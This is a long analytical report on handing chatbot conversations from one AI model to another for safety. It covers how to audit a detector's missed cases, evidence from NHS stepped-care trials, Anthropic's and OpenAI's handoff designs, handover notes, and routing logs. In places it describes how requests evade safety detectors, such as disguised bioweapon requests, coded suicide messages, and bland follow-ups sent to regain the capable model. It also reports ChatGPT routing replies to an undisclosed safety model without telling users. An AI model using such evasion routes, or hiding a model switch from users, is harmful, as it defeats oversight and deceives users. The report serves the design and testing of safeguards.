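The most direct way to find missed conversations is to have trained reviewers read a random sample of the unflagged ones. Even if they find no misses, many could remain. For example, if 0.1% of unflagged conversations were misses, reviewers who read 3,000 would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of finding none. So if they find none, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. In ten million unflagged conversations, that still allows up to about 10,000 misses.

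If an audit of a large sample of n conversations finds no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. This estimate assumes that reviewers recognise every miss they read. If they recognise only 80%, the limit for 3,000 conversations rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, or 12,500 in ten million. Reviewers could realistically overlook some misses, since pairs of clinicians in OpenAI's tests agreed on only 71% to 77% of answers.

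A limit of 0.1% is also very loose, since it is twice OpenAI's base rate of 0.05% of messages for suicidal thoughts or intent. With no detector at all, a random sample of 3,000 messages would contain an average of 1.5 such messages, and about 22% of samples would contain none. Finding no misses in a sample of this size therefore can't show that the detector is better than having none. A detector that caught 95% would miss about 25 per million messages, so reviewers would have to read about 120,000 unflagged messages to find three misses.

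Few companies will have clinicians read that much. A large language model could read the sample first and pass anything suspicious to them, but people would also need to check some of what it cleared, since it may miss the same things as the detector. Audits also intrude on the privacy of users nobody suspects of anything, which is a reason to remove names and limit who can read the conversations.

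### Looking where misses are likely

Reviewers find more misses per hour if they concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose that 100,000 of the ten million unflagged conversations fall in this band and that 2% of them are risky. A random audit of 3,000 would include about 30 conversations from the band and, on average, less than one miss among them. If reviewers instead read 2,000 from the band and 1,000 from the rest, they would find about 40 misses in the band. With that many examples, they could see what the detector is getting wrong and whether a slightly lower threshold would help.

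The company then has to weight the results. Each conversation read from the band represents 50 conversations, while each one from the rest represents 9,900. The 40 misses therefore imply about 2,000 in the whole band. Without the weights, 40 misses in 3,000 conversations would imply about 133,000 in ten million.

Concentrating on the band also means the company learns less about the other conversations. If the 1,000 sampled from outside the band contain no misses, the upper limit on misses there is 0.3%, or about 29,700 conversations, compared with 10,000 for a purely random audit. Coded messages and farewell notes may well be among these, because the detector gives them low scores. A company should therefore keep a sizeable random sample and add targeted samples based on the known causes of misses. These could cover very long conversations, users the detector flagged in the past, requests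 for goodbye letters, and languages with little training data.

### Learning from later reports of harm

Complaints, lawsuits and news reports sometimes reveal misses that no audit found. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned such reports into a test called DelusionEval, which uses real conversation histories from people who reported psychological harm. The test measures how models respond when they take over with that history as context. A company could run its detector on similar histories to learn whether, and how early, it would have flagged them.

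Reports can also give a rough estimate of recall, since they reach the company independently of the detector. If 20 reported conversations prove risky and the detector had flagged 12 of them, the estimate is 60%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The estimate may also be too high, because the conversations that families and journalists find are often the most explicit, and those are the easiest to detect.

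Many harms never lead to a report. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell a therapist, her parents or her best friend. If nobody reads the chat history after such a death, the company may never hear of it. Reports also come late. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. By the time the company learns of a case like that, it may have replaced both the model and the detector. It then has to run the old conversation through the current versions to find out whether the problem remains.

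Audits and reports work much less well for dangerous know-how. If one message in a million asks for help with a biological weapon, only about one in 333 random audits of 3,000 messages would include such a request, even if no detector had removed any first. A person who got the help would have no reason to report it. The company can sample more heavily from unflagged conversations about virology or toxicology, and it can send test requests through the live system to see how many get past the detector. These tests cover only the kinds of request the testers thought to write, and real attackers may disguise theirs differently.

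## What stepped-care trials say about when to escalate

Even with a good detector, a company has to decide how long to leave a user with the primary model when the user's distress is building slowly. Mental health services face a similar decision. Many use stepped care, in which most patients start with a light treatment, such as self-help with some support, and move up to full psychotherapy if they don't improve. Researchers have tested stepped care in randomised trials with thousands of patients, and England runs it as a national service that records patients' symptoms at every session.

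### How the NHS moves patients up and down

The English service, NHS Talking Therapies, saw 1.24 million people in 2022–23, and more than 664,000 of them had a course of treatment. Under the March 2024 version of NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018), a clinician first assesses each patient, and the two agree on the main problem. People with milder depression and some anxiety disorders usually start with low-intensity treatment, which is guided self-help based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. High-intensity treatment is a course of therapy with a more highly trained therapist, generally lasting 12 to 20 sessions.

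People with more severe depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or social anxiety disorder should skip the first step and start with high-intensity therapy, because the service is supposed to offer low-intensity treatments only where there is evidence that they work. Someone with clear plans to act on suicidal thoughts needs a specialist service instead.

At every session, patients answer nine questions about depression (the PHQ-9) and seven about anxiety (the GAD-7), and rate how much their problems disrupt daily life. Patients with certain conditions, such as PTSD, also fill in a questionnaire for that condition.

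| | Depression (PHQ-9, 0 to 27) | Anxiety (GAD-7, 0 to 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Score that counts as a clinical case | 10 or more | 8 or more |
| Smallest change that counts as reliable | 6 points | 4 points |

A patient counts as reliably recovered if they start as a case on at least one scale, finish below the cut-off on both, and improve by a reliable amount on at least one without getting reliably worse on the other. A depression score that falls from 11 to 9 crosses the cut-off, but a two-point change could easily be chance. A patient whose score falls from 20 to 13 has improved but is still a case.

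Clinicians and their supervisors use these scores in scheduled reviews. They move a patient to more intensive treatment if there is no improvement, to lighter treatment if that has become more suitable, and out of the service if the patient needs a different one or none. Anyone who still has symptoms above the clinical threshold after low-intensity treatment should get at least one full course of high-intensity therapy.

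NHS England also warns services not to discharge patients as soon as they cross the cut-off. Some people would have recovered anyway and have learned nothing that would help them next time, so they are more likely to relapse. The manual recommends a written plan for setbacks and suggests follow-up sessions three to six months later. It describes a trial in which most patients with social anxiety had recovered on the two general scales by the middle of treatment, but their disability did not fall markedly until the end of the full course. A therapist who relied on the general scales might have stopped too early.

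### Better than usual care, though perhaps not because of the steps

According to Bower and Gilbody's *Stepped care in psychological therapies* (2005), stepped care assumes that light treatments work as well as traditional therapy for at least some patients, that they make better use of limited resources, and that patients and professionals accept them. It also has to be self-correcting, meaning that someone monitors each patient's progress and changes the treatment if it isn't working.

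The evidence for the first assumption was weaker than it looked. Five of six trials reported that computerised CBT was as good as CBT with a therapist, but the trials had only 6 to 38 patients per group. Bower and Gilbody looked at four trials that had found no statistically significant differences. In 9 of the 32 comparisons, the difference between treatments was medium or large by the usual conventions, but the trials were too small to distinguish it from chance.

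Later trials gave clearer evidence on a different question, whether stepped care is better than usual care. *Stepped care treatment delivery for depression* (van Straten, Hill and colleagues, 2015) pooled ten trials with 4,580 patients. After six months, patients in stepped care were better off than those in usual care by 0.34 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen stepped-care patient would be doing better than a randomly chosen usual-care patient about 60% of the time.

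However, only two of the ten trials increased the intensity of treatment step by step. In the other eight, patients might start with a fairly intensive therapy or with medication. In all these trials, staff checked progress at set times and changed or added to the treatment if the patient hadn't improved enough. The pooled result is therefore better evidence for regular review than for starting everyone on low-intensity treatment.

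Other reviews suggest a modest benefit that depends on the patients. *The clinical effectiveness of stepped care systems for depression* (2014) covered 14 studies and estimated that stepped care raises the odds of recovery by 31% compared with usual care. If 40% of patients would recover under usual care, about 47% would recover under stepped care. A review of 18 trials, summarised by Physician's Weekly, found a significant effect only in studies whose patients had moderately severe average symptoms at the start. *The Efficacy and Cost-Effectiveness of Stepped Care Prevention and Treatment*, which focused on systems that begin with self-help, found a significant benefit for anxiety but not for depression. There is also less evidence than the number of reviews suggests. *Effectiveness of stepped care for mental health disorders* (2024) gathered ten systematic reviews, which covered only 38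 primary studies between them.

*Effectiveness of Stepped Care Psychological Interventions in Children and Adolescents*, a review of trials, shows why the comparison group matters. Young people in stepped care improved by 1.22 standard deviations between the start and end of treatment, a very large change. But the difference from the control groups was only 0.09, and could have been zero. A chat company that looked only at whether users seemed calmer after a handoff could mistakenly credit the handoff, since many crises pass whichever model is answering.

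### Starting light or starting at the right level

None of these comparisons with usual care shows whether patients do better starting with light treatment or getting the right level of treatment from the outset. In 2014, Hill, Kuyken and Richards noted in *Developing stepped care treatment for depression (STEPS)* that no trial had yet tested whether stepped care for depression was as effective as the alternatives and more efficient.

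Bower and Gilbody describe an early trial of stepped care for bulimia, an eating disorder. It compared 16 sessions of CBT with a stepped system that gave patients a self-help manual for eight weeks, then offered eight sessions to those who were still ill. After 18 months, 40% of the stepped group and 41% of the other group were in remission. With 55 patients in each group, the trial was too small to establish that the stepped system worked as well with less therapy. In the stepped group, 38% of patients also sought extra treatment elsewhere, compared with 17% in the other group, so other services may have provided some of the treatment that the stepped system avoided.

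*Incorporating a Stepped Care Approach Into Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, a more recent trial, also found no clear gain from adding steps to an online programme. Patients improved with either the programme alone or a stepped version, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) is the most informative comparison for handoffs. Stratified care, or matched care, means predicting at the outset which level of treatment a patient needs. The trial included 951 patients with depression or anxiety disorders in four NHS services in northern England. The researchers randomly assigned the 30 clinicians who did the first assessments to use either matched or stepped care. They randomised clinicians instead of patients so that no clinician would have to switch between the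 two methods.

In the matched group, the clinician entered the patient's answers into a computer program during the assessment. The program predicted the patient's chance of full remission from scores for depression, anxiety, daily functioning and personality traits, along with employment status and ethnicity. It classed patients with a poor chance as complex and recommended high-intensity therapy for them. It classed the rest as "standard" and recommended low-intensity treatment, with the option to move up later, unless they had a condition such as PTSD for which guidelines recommend going straight to high-intensity therapy. Clinicians discussed the recommendation with the patient, and the final choice agreed with it about 90% of the time.

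Low-intensity treatment lasted up to eight half-hour sessions and high-intensity treatment up to 20 one-hour sessions. Patients counted as improved if their depression score had fallen by at least 6 points and was below 10 at their last session.

| | Matched care | Stepped care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 583 | 368 |
| Started with high-intensity therapy | 49% | 21% |
| Had high-intensity therapy at some point | 57% | 29% |
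| Depression improved, all patients | 52.3% | 45.1% |
| Depression improved, standard patients | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Depression improved, complex patients | 39.4% | 33.8% |
| Dropped out of treatment | 30.6% | 30.7% |

Matched care cost an extra £104.50 per patient, and about seven more patients in every 100 improved. The improvement rates exclude patients whose depression scores started below the clinical cut-off. Delgadillo and colleagues calculated that matched care had a 50% chance of being good value if the health service would pay £1,320 for each additional improved patient, and a 90% chance at £3,050. For anxiety, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

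The trial is good evidence that this version of matched care beat stepped care for depression, but weaker evidence that prediction was the reason. Delgadillo and colleagues expected complex patients to benefit most, but the clear gain was among standard patients, and the difference for complex patients could have been chance. Only 27% of the matched group were complex, yet 49% started with high-intensity therapy. As Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge, the benefit may have come from giving more people the stronger treatment, whoever they were. The matched group also had longer treatment, so their final scores came later on average and they had more time to recover.

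Matching has also done slightly better than usual care. *Economic evaluation of the Target-D platform to match depression management* reports on a trial of a tool that predicts how severe a person's depression will be in three months and suggests care accordingly. After three months, symptoms were 0.16 standard deviations lower than under usual care. That is about half the effect van Straten and colleagues found for stepped care, but the patients and follow-up times differed, so the comparison doesn't show that stepping works better than matching.

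This is a reason for a company not to spend too much effort predicting exactly who will benefit. If the receiving model is clearly better for distressed users and only slightly worse for others, lowering the threshold for a handoff could do more good than a more accurate detector.

### Patients lost between the steps

Stepped care can correct a wrong start only if the patients who need more treatment get it. In the stepped group of Delgadillo and colleagues' trial, 289 patients started at low intensity, and only 28 of them moved to a higher intensity.

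A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. In the bulimia trial, 39% of patients had recovered at the end of the first step, so suppose that 40% of the 289 recovered at low intensity. That makes 116 recoveries and leaves 173 people who needed more. If half of the 28 who moved up then recovered, the total would be 130, or 45%, which matches the improvement rate for the whole stepped group. The table compares this with some alternatives.

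| What happens to the 173 who need more | Reach the higher step | Recover there | Recover in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trial, with half recovering | 28 | 14 | 130 (45%) |
| Same number move up, but all recover | 28 | 28 | 144 (50%) |
| 64% move up and half recover | 111 | 55 | 171 (59%) |
| All move up and half recover | 173 | 87 | 203 (70%) |

Getting everyone to the existing higher step would add 73 recoveries, while making that step perfect would add only 14. The 64% comes from the bulimia trial, where 16 of the 25 patients who were still ill after the first step took up the therapy they were offered. The last two rows are probably optimistic, because people who don't respond to a light treatment may be harder to help. Some of the 173 may also have felt well enough to stop, even though they didn't meet the trial's strict definition of recovery. Still, the higher step can't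 help the whole group much when only one in six of those who need it reach it.

Many patients leave before anyone can move them up to more intensive treatment. About 30% of patients in each group of Delgadillo and colleagues' trial dropped out. Others refuse the first step. Bower and Gilbody cite a study in which just over half of the patients waiting for CBT accepted self-help in the meantime.

Other patients get stuck waiting between steps. The national standard is that 75% of patients have their first session within six weeks and 95% within 18 weeks, but this covers only the wait to enter the service. NHS England tells services not to meet it by making patients wait longer between steps. Moving up a step also usually means starting again with a new therapist.

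*Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies* (Thew, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to avoid both problems. Ten therapists trained in both low- and high-intensity methods treated 43 patients, switching between the two as needed. Treatment took an average of 148 days and about 11 sessions, compared with 269 days and 15 or 16 sessions for similar patients who had low-intensity and then high-intensity treatment. The reliable recovery rate was 54.1%, against 44.7% in the comparison group, although with so few patients this difference could be due to chance.

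Fewer patients dropped out in the blended group (22.9%) than among all similar patients who had started at low intensity, whether or not they later moved up (43.6%). That difference was no longer significant when Thew and colleagues repeated the analysis with a larger set of matched patients. Slightly more patients in the blended group got reliably worse, which could also be due to chance. Because the study wasn't randomised, its support for keeping one therapist is promising but not firm.

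A patient can also stay too long in a treatment that isn't working. NHS England reports that services have higher overall recovery rates if they move more of the patients who didn't recover at low intensity up to high intensity. This is what one would expect if delay does harm, though such services may also be better run in other ways. Escalating too early wastes therapists' time, and NHS England lists moving patients up without trying low intensity first as a mark of poorly performing services. That is somewhat at odds with Delgadillo and colleagues' trial, in which standard patients did better in the group where more people started at high intensity.

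### Rules a company could borrow

The best-supported lesson is to check at set points whether the user is getting better, and to change something if not. A company could review a conversation ten messages after the first sign of distress, or when a user comes back in distress for a third time. If the user hadn't improved, the system would hand the conversation to the more cautious model, even if no single message had scored above the usual threshold. The company would need to test which numbers work best, but a fixed review point makes it less likely that a user will spend weeks talking to a model that isn't helping.

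In the handoff rule, lack of improvement is evidence about a, the harm that a handoff would avert, as well as about the probability of risk. If several sensible answers from the primary model have changed nothing, more of them probably won't help. But the receiving model may not help any more than the primary one. Delgadillo and colleagues suspect that some of their complex patients had long-term conditions that don't respond to anything the service offers. For a user like that, the next step should probably be a handoff to a person.

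A clearly high risk is a reason to skip the review and hand off the conversation at once, just as some patients skip low-intensity treatment. A user who describes a plan for suicide should also get immediate help reaching a crisis service, since Talking Therapies sends such patients to specialists.

A low risk score is a poor reason to be less careful. NHS England notes that among people in contact with mental health services who died by suicide, four out of five had been rated "low risk" at their most recent contact. It therefore tells clinicians to stop sorting patients into low, medium and high risk, and to make a safety plan with everyone. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a primary model that can respond well to suicidal thoughts without waiting for a handoff.

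A company also needs a rule for returning users to the primary model. It could adapt the NHS definition of reliable recovery, which requires both a score below the cut-off and a drop too large to be noise. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and a user's risk score often moves by 0.10 between messages even when the risk hasn't changed. A fall from 0.62 to 0.58 should not send the user back to the primary model, but a fall to 0.30 might. Even then, the system could check again in the user's next conversation, much as a therapist books a follow-up session. The score should also track the user's risk rather than the current topic, because a user who has stopped mentioning suicide when the conversation turns to homework may be no safer than before.

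Thew and colleagues' results also give some support to keeping the same model and changing how it behaves, which avoids starting over with a new one. Anthropic's standing instructions, which greatly improved Fable 5.1's behaviour, work this way. If a company does switch models, the new model should at least do something different. Bower and Gilbody mention the concern that moving a patient to a more intensive form of an approach that has already failed may be counterproductive. A larger model that gives the same advice at greater length could have the same problem.

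### Where the comparison breaks down

A handoff between models takes seconds, so it avoids most of the losses from waiting. But users can still leave, so the multiplication in the worked example still applies. If a handoff would help in 100 conversations, the detector catches 70 of them, and 80% of those users keep talking after the switch, 56 users get whatever benefit the receiving model offers.

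The argument for starting with the lightest treatment is also weaker for AI models. Stepped care exists largely because there are too few therapists, whereas a company can run many copies of the more cautious model. The remaining drawback of escalating early is the usual harm from false alarms, so a company can escalate on much weaker evidence than a clinic would want.

Stepped care and model handoffs differ most in what the higher step offers. High-intensity therapies have been through clinical trials, while companies have chosen receiving models mainly by testing how well their answers follow a policy. The model meant to be the higher step sometimes scored worse on those tests. For example, GPT-5.2's reasoning version scored below its fast version on delusions. Moving more patients to high-intensity therapy helped in Delgadillo and colleagues' trial, but moving more conversations to another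 model could do harm if that model is no better.

The patients were different too. Delgadillo and colleagues' trial excluded people with psychosis, bipolar disorder or an acute risk of suicide, because the services don't treat them. Those people are close to the users OpenAI had in mind when it began rerouting conversations about acute distress. The trials are more informative about people whose depression or anxiety lasts for months, so they are probably a better guide to emotional reliance or a slow decline than to a single night's crisis.

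Chat products also rarely measure how their users are doing. Talking Therapies has outcome data for 98.5% of patients who have a course of treatment, because it asks about their symptoms at every session. Services that asked only at the beginning and end tended to overestimate their success, since patients with missing final scores had usually done worse. A user who stops replying to a chatbot is even harder to assess, because they may feel better, have given up on the chatbot or be in danger. Stepped care depends on changing the treatment when a patient isn't improving, and a company can't do the same for its users without some measure of improvement.

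Stepped care offers almost no guidance for containment. Bower and Gilbody think it suits conditions in which starting treatment at too low a step does little harm, and give bulimia as a better candidate than anorexia. Containment doesn't meet that condition, because one answer can be enough to do the harm.

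## Carrying out the switch

Designers of a handoff system must choose not only when to switch models but also how long the receiving model stays and what it can read. OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about how long it stays.

### One message or the rest of the conversation

According to the statement Willison reproduced, ChatGPT's 2025 routing worked message by message, so a reasoning model could answer one message and the usual model could answer the next. In Claude's apps, a handoff lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

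Switching for one message limits the damage from a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags the third message of a 20-message conversation and nothing after it, the user gets one weaker answer, compared with 18 under a sticky handoff. But it works badly when the risk score hovers around the threshold. With a threshold of 0.60 and scores of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.61, a distressed user would switch models with each message, perhaps getting a different tone and different advice. A sticky handoff avoids this and, in containment, also stops an attacker from getting back to the capable model with a bland follow-up such as "go on".

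Sticky handoffs also save computation. Anthropic's API keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over a conversation and sends later requests straight to that model, so the company doesn't keep running a primary model that its detector would probably block again. With per-message switching, each model needs its own stored version of the conversation, and on Claude these versions expire after five minutes or an hour.

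Frequent switching may also lower quality. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied single handoffs during long computing tasks and concluded that switching at every step would probably let errors build up, but didn't test this directly.

### Anthropic's procedure, step by step

Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes the most fully documented handoff. The detector can block a request before the primary model writes anything or partway through its answer. It usually reports a category, such as cybersecurity or biology. In the default setup, the system then reruns the request on the model Anthropic recommends for that category. If Anthropic recommends none, the refusal stands. Developers can instead name up to three models for the system to try in order.

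When the block comes before any output, the user sees only the receiving model's answer, which takes longer to appear because the wait includes the blocked attempt.

A block partway through an answer is harder to handle. If the app shows text as the model writes it, the text already on the screen stays and the receiving model continues from there. In that case, the receiving model gets only the visible text, without the primary model's reasoning or any half-finished action. If the app waits for complete answers, the system drops the partial answer and the receiving model writes a new one.

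If the receiving model continues the partial answer, no text disappears while the user is reading. But when the switch is for containment, the weaker model then builds on an opening that the most capable model wrote. This method would suit conversations with distressed users even less, because the receiving model might have to continue a paragraph that endorses a delusion. A new reply that openly corrects the first would probably be better.

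Claude's apps show a notice of the switch and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Developers get a marker where one model's text ends and the other's begins.

The user can return to the primary model at any time, but the detector reads the whole conversation, including the flagged text. Anthropic warns that the same request may trigger another handoff, and suggests editing the earlier message first. A biologist who has moved on to formatting references could be switched again because of a question asked an hour earlier. Users can also turn automatic switching off. The conversation then pauses when a request is flagged, and the user can edit the request or send it to a less capable model.

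Programming agents often divide long jobs among sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model that each handle one part. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that only the blocked sub-agent moves to the receiving model, while the rest of the session stays on Fable 5. This keeps most of a legitimate job on the better model, but it also lets Fable 5 continue a project that has already triggered the detector, with only the checks on its own requests to stop it. Developers have to set up the handoff for each sub-agent's requests, and a blocked request without it ends in a refusal.

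The handoff can also fail if the receiving model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit. The system then returns the refusal and names a model to try directly. That is a sensible default for containment, because a failed handoff doesn't result in dangerous help. In cases of distress, the primary model should answer instead, with stricter instructions and a crisis notice, because someone who has just mentioned suicide shouldn't get an empty reply.

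### How well models continue each other's conversations

A receiving model has to continue a conversation it didn't write. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects performance in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, using nine models from several companies. One model wrote every reply except the last, and another wrote the last. The team compared the result with the second model's performance when it had written every reply itself.

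One test measured how well models follow instructions that accumulate over three messages. Switching models during the conversation had a statistically significant effect on the success rate in 18 of 72 pairings, where chance alone would produce about four. The largest gain was 13 percentage points, when GPT-5 nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the largest drop was about 8 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5 nano. Some of the gains may only reflect better early replies, because the score covered instructions from every message.

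A company can't tell from two models' separate scores how well one will take over from the other. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through a candidate model before using it. Testing every pair in depth may be unnecessary, since two numbers per model explained 70% to 74% of the variation in the effects of switching. One measures how much a model influences its successors, and the other measures how strongly it reacts to other models' conversations.

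Handoffs may work better in chat than in programming, where a stronger model that inherited the full record closed less than half of the quality gap. Ganz and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user reveals the requirements a piece at a time. The stronger Claude model recovered 86% of its advantage in these conversations, because the decisive information arrived only after the switch. Distressed users often reveal things gradually too, so these conversations are a closer comparison than programming. The results are also mildly reassuring for containment, since a weaker Claude model that took over such conversations kept 31% of the stronger model's advantage, compared with 50% in programming.

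Li and colleagues' results are less reassuring. They had Kimi K3, a large model, start difficult programming jobs and pass them to the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B 45% of the way through. The pair solved 72.6% of the jobs, almost the same as the 73.5% that Kimi K3 solved alone. The jobs were harmless, but the results add to the concern that a containment handoff may come too late.

The team also tried letting the capable model decide when to hand over a job. Kimi K3 never handed one over, although its instructions described the signs that a job was ready, and another model, GLM-5.3, did so in only 6 of 113 jobs. A safety handoff probably shouldn't depend on the primary model to start it either.

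The form in which the successor receives the history also matters. When Kimi K3 took over from Qwen three-quarters of the way through, it succeeded in 37.2% of jobs with the whole record in its context and in 50.4% with the record in a file it could consult. Ganz and colleagues found that a summary written by the outgoing model also helped a stronger successor somewhat. With a weaker successor, a summary preserved about as much of the stronger model's advantage as the full record did (56% and 72% in the two pairs, compared with 50% and 79%). Summarising the history is therefore a poor way to contain dangerous know-how. Leaving out the primary model's answers would work better, although the user could paste them back in.

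### Taking over from a model that made things worse

When a user is in distress, the conversation history may already contain harmful replies. In the DelusionEval test by Moore and colleagues, the original replies, most of which came from GPT-4o, showed behaviours linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief, at a rate of 86.2%. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 15.6%.

Much of that drop probably came from the choice of conversations. The researchers had picked ones in which the original model behaved badly, and GPT-4o itself scored only 50.3% when it answered the same messages again. A fairer estimate of the gain from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 is therefore about 35 points instead of 71. A newer or different model also isn't always safer. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% for the original models and only 5.0% for the small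 Qwen3.5-9B.

The switch protected users less when the new model received more of the earlier conversation. With 350 earlier messages added, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is a reason to switch early, before a long harmful history builds up.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* found that a long history can also help. It tested five models on a 116-turn conversation in which a role-played user came to believe that reality was a simulation. As the history grew, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond worse, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. This was a single invented conversation, so it deserves less weight than Moore and colleagues' real conversations from 18 people. Still, the results suggest that some models use the history as evidence that the user is unwell,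 while others stick to the position they took earlier in it. A company should test its receiving model on long, harmful histories before relying on it.

### What the receiving model should be told

The models in that study could not tell that another model had written the earlier replies. The safer ones often took responsibility for past mistakes to make the change of course feel less like a betrayal. Taking responsibility also seems a good approach to promises the primary model may have made, such as agreeing never to mention a helpline or offering to finish a farewell letter the next day. In one of Khraishi and colleagues' tests, models sometimes stuck to a predecessor's answers even though they still had the source text, so a receiving model may keep a harmful promise by default. A company could instruct the receiving model to keep harmless commitments and openly withdraw dangerous ones.

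The receiving model should probably also be told why the detector flagged the conversation. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a separate study, gave the answering model a score for how delusional the user's latest message sounded, which slowed or reversed the escalation of delusional talk in several families of models. But the note should convey uncertainty. In the earlier example, only 4.5% of flags for suicidal thoughts were right, so a note stating that the user is suicidal would be wrong about 19 times in 20.

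A distress handoff should carry over memory and standing instructions, or the user may have to repeat a painful disclosure. When the handoff is for containment, losing some context is useful. The Opus models that take over from Fable 5.1 can't read its private reasoning, so Anthropic's system drops that reasoning and they get only what Fable 5.1 wrote openly.

Research on programming agents offers a possible format for a handoff note. *Handoff Debt* (2026) tested notes with fixed headings for what changed, what evidence the first agent saw, what is still uncertain, what to check and what may need undoing. Free-form summaries were competitive in several conditions. The fixed headings helped most when the first agent had run tests whose results weren't visible in the files.

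Hospitals have better evidence that structured handovers prevent harm. The I-PASS programme is for doctors passing patients to the next shift, and its name stands for what they should cover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (including what to do if things go wrong) and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced I-PASS.

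| Per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. Spoken handovers took no longer, at about two and a half minutes per patient. The study had no control group, so other improvements could explain part of the drop, although the third row is evidence against a general fall in harm. The programme also included training and observation, so the drop can't all be attributed to the checklist.

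Later evidence is similar but weaker. In a 2023 study of 32 hospitals, Starmer and colleagues found that handover-related harms reported by clinicians fell by 47%, though such reports are less reliable than a review of patients' records. In a 2018 randomised trial in eight intensive care units, Parent and colleagues found that clinicians were less often unprepared after a poor handover, but there was no clear change in how long patients stayed.

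A receiving model can read the entire conversation, whereas a doctor going home may know things that were never written down. A note between models therefore mostly adds emphasis, and may help less than one between doctors. The easiest part of I-PASS to copy is the last step, in which the receiver restates the handoff. Before answering, the receiving model could privately restate the risk, any promises not yet kept and the next step, and a second check could compare that restatement with the conversation.

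### Recording which model answered

Without a record of which model wrote each reply, a company can't trace a bad answer to its source or measure whether handoffs help. Khraishi and colleagues advise logging the model for every turn and watching the first reply after a switch especially closely. The evaluation software Inspect already logs which model produced each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

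Bricken and colleagues warn that in Anthropic's system, statistics based on the model a customer requested will be wrong whenever another model answered. In a sticky handoff, later replies contain no marker of the switch, so the developer has to check the usage record for it. Ordinary error monitoring doesn't detect blocks because they count as successful responses. Anthropic recommends counting blocks and completed handoffs separately and raising an alarm when the gap between them grows.

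Such a log is sensitive even if it contains none of the conversation. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, surveyed eleven systems that pass requests to AI models. At least six could record the model and the caller for each request without storing the text, and some did so by default. An employer who runs such a system might use these records to try to work out which employees ask about their health or about self-harm.

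Chen then tested how much these choices reveal, using 1.7 million real requests from public collections. Someone who saw 20 decisions by RouteLLM, a router built to save money, could tell a user who often asked medical questions from one who never did about 71% of the time. With a router that sorts requests by subject, the figure was 92%. These figures are rough because the language models that labelled the medical requests had failed a quality check. A log of safety handoffs would probably reveal more, since an entry showing a switch to a crisis model makes the topic almost obvious.

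Reusing the first handoff decision for a whole conversation adds little privacy. When Chen tried it, the success rate fell only from 72% to 69%. Hiding the individual entries doesn't help much either, because the total number of requests sent to each model revealed most of the information. Treating sensitive and ordinary requests alike can fix this for single requests, but a safety handoff exists to treat them differently. The remaining protection is to set strict limits on who can see the log and how long the company keeps it. Most entries will also be false alarms, so anyone who read the log as a list of people at risk would usually be wrong.

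Chen's study also shows that an ordinary router can work against a safety handoff. RouteLLM sends requests to a strong or a weak model to balance quality against price. At a setting where half of ordinary requests went to the strong model, RouteLLM sent it requests about self-harm 24 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. On 164 distinct prompts that weren't in the exploratory data, the gap was 19 points, with a plausible range of 12 to 26. A second router showed no clear gap on new prompts.

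Chen didn't measure whether the strong model would have answered these people better. But a company that uses a router to save money should check which model gets conversations about self-harm, and let the safety detector override the router.

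## What the user is told, and what the switch does to trust

A log shows the company which model wrote each reply, but users see only what the company chooses to show them. OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a safety measure that gave users no notice when it affected their conversation. In both cases, users found out and protested.

### The unannounced switches in ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but restored GPT-4o within days after protests. In late September, users who had chosen GPT-4o found that another model was answering some of their messages. ChatGPT didn't notify them of the switch. When OpenAI announced the routing on 2 September, it hadn't mentioned how users would know that the model had changed.

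Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges between a user and ChatGPT. Technical data attached to some replies included the name of a model that OpenAI had never documented, gpt-5-chat-safety. In the most telling pair of exchanges, GPT-5 answered when the user asked ChatGPT to distil its last reply, but the safety model answered when the user made the same request while also calling a reply amazing and addressing the chatbot as "Nexus". Neither message showed any distress. One user's tests can't establish how often such switches happened, but they fit OpenAI's later explanation that the system covered "sensitive and emotional topics".

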